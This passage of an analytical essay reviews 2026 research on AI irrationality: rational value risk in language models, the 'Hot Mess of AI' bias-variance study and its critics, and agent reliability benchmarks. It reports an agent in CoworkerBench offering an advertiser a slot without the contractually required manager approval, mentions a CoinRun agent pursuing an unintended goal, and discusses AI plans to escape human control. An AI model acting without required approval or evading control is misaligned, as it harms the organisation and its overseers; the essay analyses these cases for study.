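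Qian and colleagues say their experiments fully agree with their predictions, but the numbers are noisy. Without the penalty, the taxi result had a standard deviation of 22.9 over five runs, more than the whole improvement. In Cliff Walking, two of the five strengths they tried made almost no difference.

A small gap also doesn't mean that an agent behaves well. An agent that loses 50 points in training and 50 in deployment has a gap of zero, while one that loses 5 and then 20 has a gap of 15, even though it loses less both times. The gap alone therefore isn't enough to tell which agent is more rational. The researchers report that all their agents earned reasonable rewards, so this may not have distorted their results.

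The measure can also penalise an agent for a sensible choice. Suppose that during training the game replaces 10% of moves with a step in a random direction. An agent walking along the edge has a 1 in 40 chance of falling at each of the ten squares above the drop, which loses it about 25 points on average. Keeping one square back loses only 2 points, so it is the better policy. In deployment the random steps stop, and the same policy has a rational value loss of 2. But if the agent has had no evidence of the change, its choice is still sensible, like that of someone who drinks petrol because a barman served it as gin.

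Qian and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be rational relative to its beliefs and still choose an objectively worse action. They prefer an objective measure because it is hard to find out what a model has learned, and because its behaviour is what affects people. These are good reasons to measure performance in deployment, but they don't show that every shortfall is irrational.

### Rational value risk in language models

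Two of the same researchers have applied the idea to language models. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, argue that even if developers have given a model the right values, it may fail to produce the answers that those values rank highest. They define a model's rational value risk as

expected utility of a rational model's answers − expected utility of the actual model's answers.

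The rational model is the same network with whichever parameters would give the highest expected utility.

In mathematics and programming, a right answer has a utility of 1 and a wrong answer has a utility of 0. In conversation, a language model compares the answer with a reference answer and awards 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The researchers tested Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Tülu 3 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on six benchmarks, usually collecting 64 answers to each question. They tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on competition mathematics only.

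| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH) | Competition mathematics (MathArena) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.530 | 0.997 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.139 | 0.342 | 0.992 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.042 | 0.062 | 0.885 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 0.431 |

Qian and He also measured Tülu-3-8B's risk after each stage of post-training. On MATH, it was 0.724 after training on examples, 0.361 after training on preferences and 0.342 after training with rewards for correct answers. On competition mathematics, it stayed at about 0.99. They conclude that aligning a model's values reduces its irrationality but can't remove it.

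### Is a wrong answer irrational?

For mathematics and programming, Qian and He set the rational model's score to 1, so a model's rational value risk is its error rate. Qwen2.5-72B answered 95.8% of the school problems correctly, so its risk was 0.042. By this standard, a person who can't solve an olympiad problem is irrational, even if she works carefully and admits that she is stuck.

Setting the score to 1 doesn't obviously fit the paper's own definition either. Nobody knows whether any setting of an 8-billion-parameter network could solve competition problems in general. Some setting could presumably output memorised answers to the few dozen problems in the test, but a model isn't irrational for not having those answers. The main experiments also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which is very short for a competition problem, so the limit may have caused some of the failures.

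In conversation there is no perfect answer, so a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, stood in for the rational one. The risk then measures how much a judge preferred DeepSeek's answers to the tested model's. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, Tülu-3-8B had a risk of 0.166 with an outside judge but only 0.007 when it was the judge itself. Qian and He suspect that models favour their own answers. That is plausible, but the model's own judgement is the closest the paper comes to a subjective standard, and by that standard its answers were about as good as DeepSeek's. If the two judges have different values, most of the 0.166 is value misalignment, which the measure was supposed to leave out.

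The paper has better evidence for its claim in the experiments that changed how a model chose its answer without changing its parameters. In one, the model answered a question up to 32 times and the researchers took the most common answer. In another, it always chose its most probable next token instead of picking at random. With ordinary random sampling, Llama-3.1-8B got 47.0% of the MATH questions right. How far short this falls depends on the comparison:

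| Compared with | Accuracy | Shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect answers | 100% | 53.0 |
| The most common of its own 32 answers | 78.8% | 31.8 |
| Always choosing its most probable token | 65.6% | 18.6 |

Ignorance doesn't explain the last two shortfalls, because the same parameters could do better. Bounded optimality, which takes account of limits on computation, might excuse a model for not answering 32 times, but not for the 18.6-point shortfall, because choosing the most probable token takes no extra computation. Qian and He describe the effect of randomness as small, which is true of the other two models they tested but not of this one. However, the user or developer decides how randomly a model picks its tokens, so the fault may lie in how people run the model.

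A subjective standard is more lenient. If a model works through a problem, comes to believe that the answer is 12 and says 12, it has acted as a rational agent with that belief would. The model may have made a mistake in its reasoning, but it didn't make another by giving the answer it believed.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Taking the most common answer helps only if the model's wrong answers are scattered. If it makes the same mistake every time, a vote will just confirm the mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of each kind. They asked a model the same question many times and used a standard result from statistics:

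error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its individual answers spread around that average. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. Unlike a coherence norm, this measure does not directly concern whether beliefs or preferences fit together.

Suppose a question has four options and A is right. We can write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If a model chooses A in four attempts out of ten and each other option in two, its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The squared distance between this average and the right answer is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48.

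| Ten attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| A four times; B, C and D twice each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The models fixed software bugs and answered questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, such as how they would react to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each task.

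The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half had a clearly higher share, although both halves were about equally accurate. Telling the models to reason for longer had a much weaker effect, slightly lowering the share for most of them. Averaging several answers also lowered it, but an agent can't use averaging to correct an action it can't undo, such as sending an email.

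Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. The share of their errors due to variance fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew from about 47,000 parameters to 5 million, bias fell faster than variance. They infer that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. They think future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In a blog post about the paper, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted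 by French poetry.

### The dispute over the hot mess

Critics objected that a share of the error doesn't measure its size. In the table above, the model that is right nine times out of ten has the highest "incoherence", and the one that is always wrong has none. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, accepted that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as coherent on this measure, but replied that the measure is meant to describe what failures look like, however many there are. He argued that AI companies are already trying to reduce total error but aren't deliberately reducing one component more than the other. He also thinks it would be safer if a powerful model's errors were mostly variance, because its bad behaviour would then be less likely to be consistent across copies or over time.

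That seems right for harms that take sustained effort, such as a long plan to escape human control. It is less reassuring when a single bad action can cause a disaster.

The critics' other main objection is that question difficulty could explain why the share of error due to variance rises with longer reasoning. Models reason for longer on harder questions and make more mistakes on them. Unless consistent pursuit of a wrong goal also becomes more common as questions get harder, that share will rise. Comparing attempts at the same question deals with part of this objection. But on some questions a long argument might plausibly lead to any of the four options, while a short one leads to only one or two. The trend would then come from the questions rather than from a fault in the models. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that the effect of model size is complex but called the trend with task length extremely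 robust, which may well be true but doesn't address the critics' objection about its cause.

They also argued that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not from a tendency to aim at something else. Sohl-Dickstein said he found this distinction confusing, and he expects measured trends to be a better guide to very capable systems than thought experiments. But the distinction matters for rationality, because a network that fails to follow a path because it is too small isn't aiming for a different one.

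How we describe an outcome also affects which errors count as random. Suppose a model answers a birthday question by picking one of the 365 dates at random. If we score the date it gives, exactly half of its error is variance. If we score only whether it guessed or declined, all of its error is bias, because it guesses every time.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts. The first is how far a model's behaviour departs, on average, from its training objective, and the second is how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. The habit of guessing belongs to the second part, because the reward favoured it. Only the first part and the variance are failures to achieve the training objective. The researchers believe the second part was small in their experiments, but expect it to dominate if developers give very capable models badly chosen objectives.

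### Slips, habits and inability

The most capable models still fail some tasks that they complete on other attempts. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) gave AI agents a simulated working day in an organisation, with other models playing their colleagues. Each agent attempted 100 tasks three times. The best agent, Astra 6.2, solved 84% of the tasks at least once but only 50% all three times.

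In one task the agent schedules a television station's programmes, and a network broadcast displaces a show that an advertiser has paid for. A contract in the agent's files requires the sales manager's written approval before anyone offers the advertiser a new slot. Astra waited for approval in one of three runs. In the other two it made the offer without approval, and in one of those it then tried to withdraw the offer.

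The model was capable of avoiding these two failures, since it succeeded with the same files in the other run. If each run is a separate believer, the three runs don't contradict one another. But in the two runs where it made the offer, the model had a good reason to wait and didn't act on it, which is a failure of substantive rationality even if chance decided which runs would fail. Similarly, if an office worker who usually checks the contract forgets one afternoon, we might call that a lapse of reason, but few people would call her irrational.

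Some inconsistency isn't a fault. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a good opponent is to choose at random. Similarly, if an instruction has two reasonable readings, an agent that follows one today and the other tomorrow may be reasonable both times. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, and all ten times on about 36%. It attributes such inconsistency partly to ambiguous tasks.

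Errors that look random in one task can also form a pattern across many. The agents in Barres and colleagues' test passed 92.8% of the technically difficult checks but only 61.3% of those that called for discretion and fairness. Longer reasoning reduced failures to act by 30% but failures to hold back by only 10%. Nobody could have predicted in which run an agent would make the advertiser an offer, but the agents systematically tended to do too much. This tendency may not be unique to machines, because professionals who worked the same simulated days did no better on discretion.

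A consistent error is harder to interpret. On an expenses task in *SaaS-Bench*, one model scored 0.10 in all three runs. It might have been unable to do the task, or it might have misread the task in the same way each time. A system can also fail consistently because it is competently pursuing another goal, as the CoinRun agent may have been. A systematic error is irrational when the system has evidence of its mistake and can use that evidence. The doctors who broke the conjunction rule met this condition, because they recognised the mistake once someone pointed it out.

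A model that can't solve a problem and says so isn't irrational, but a model can handle its inability badly. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) looked at how uncertain models were about each token as they reasoned. In 14 of 23 combinations of model and test, uncertainty near the start predicted a wrong answer better than uncertainty over the whole of the reasoning, so there was often an early warning. If a model can detect that warning and still confidently states a wrong answer, it is at fault for its confidence rather than for being unable to solve the problem.
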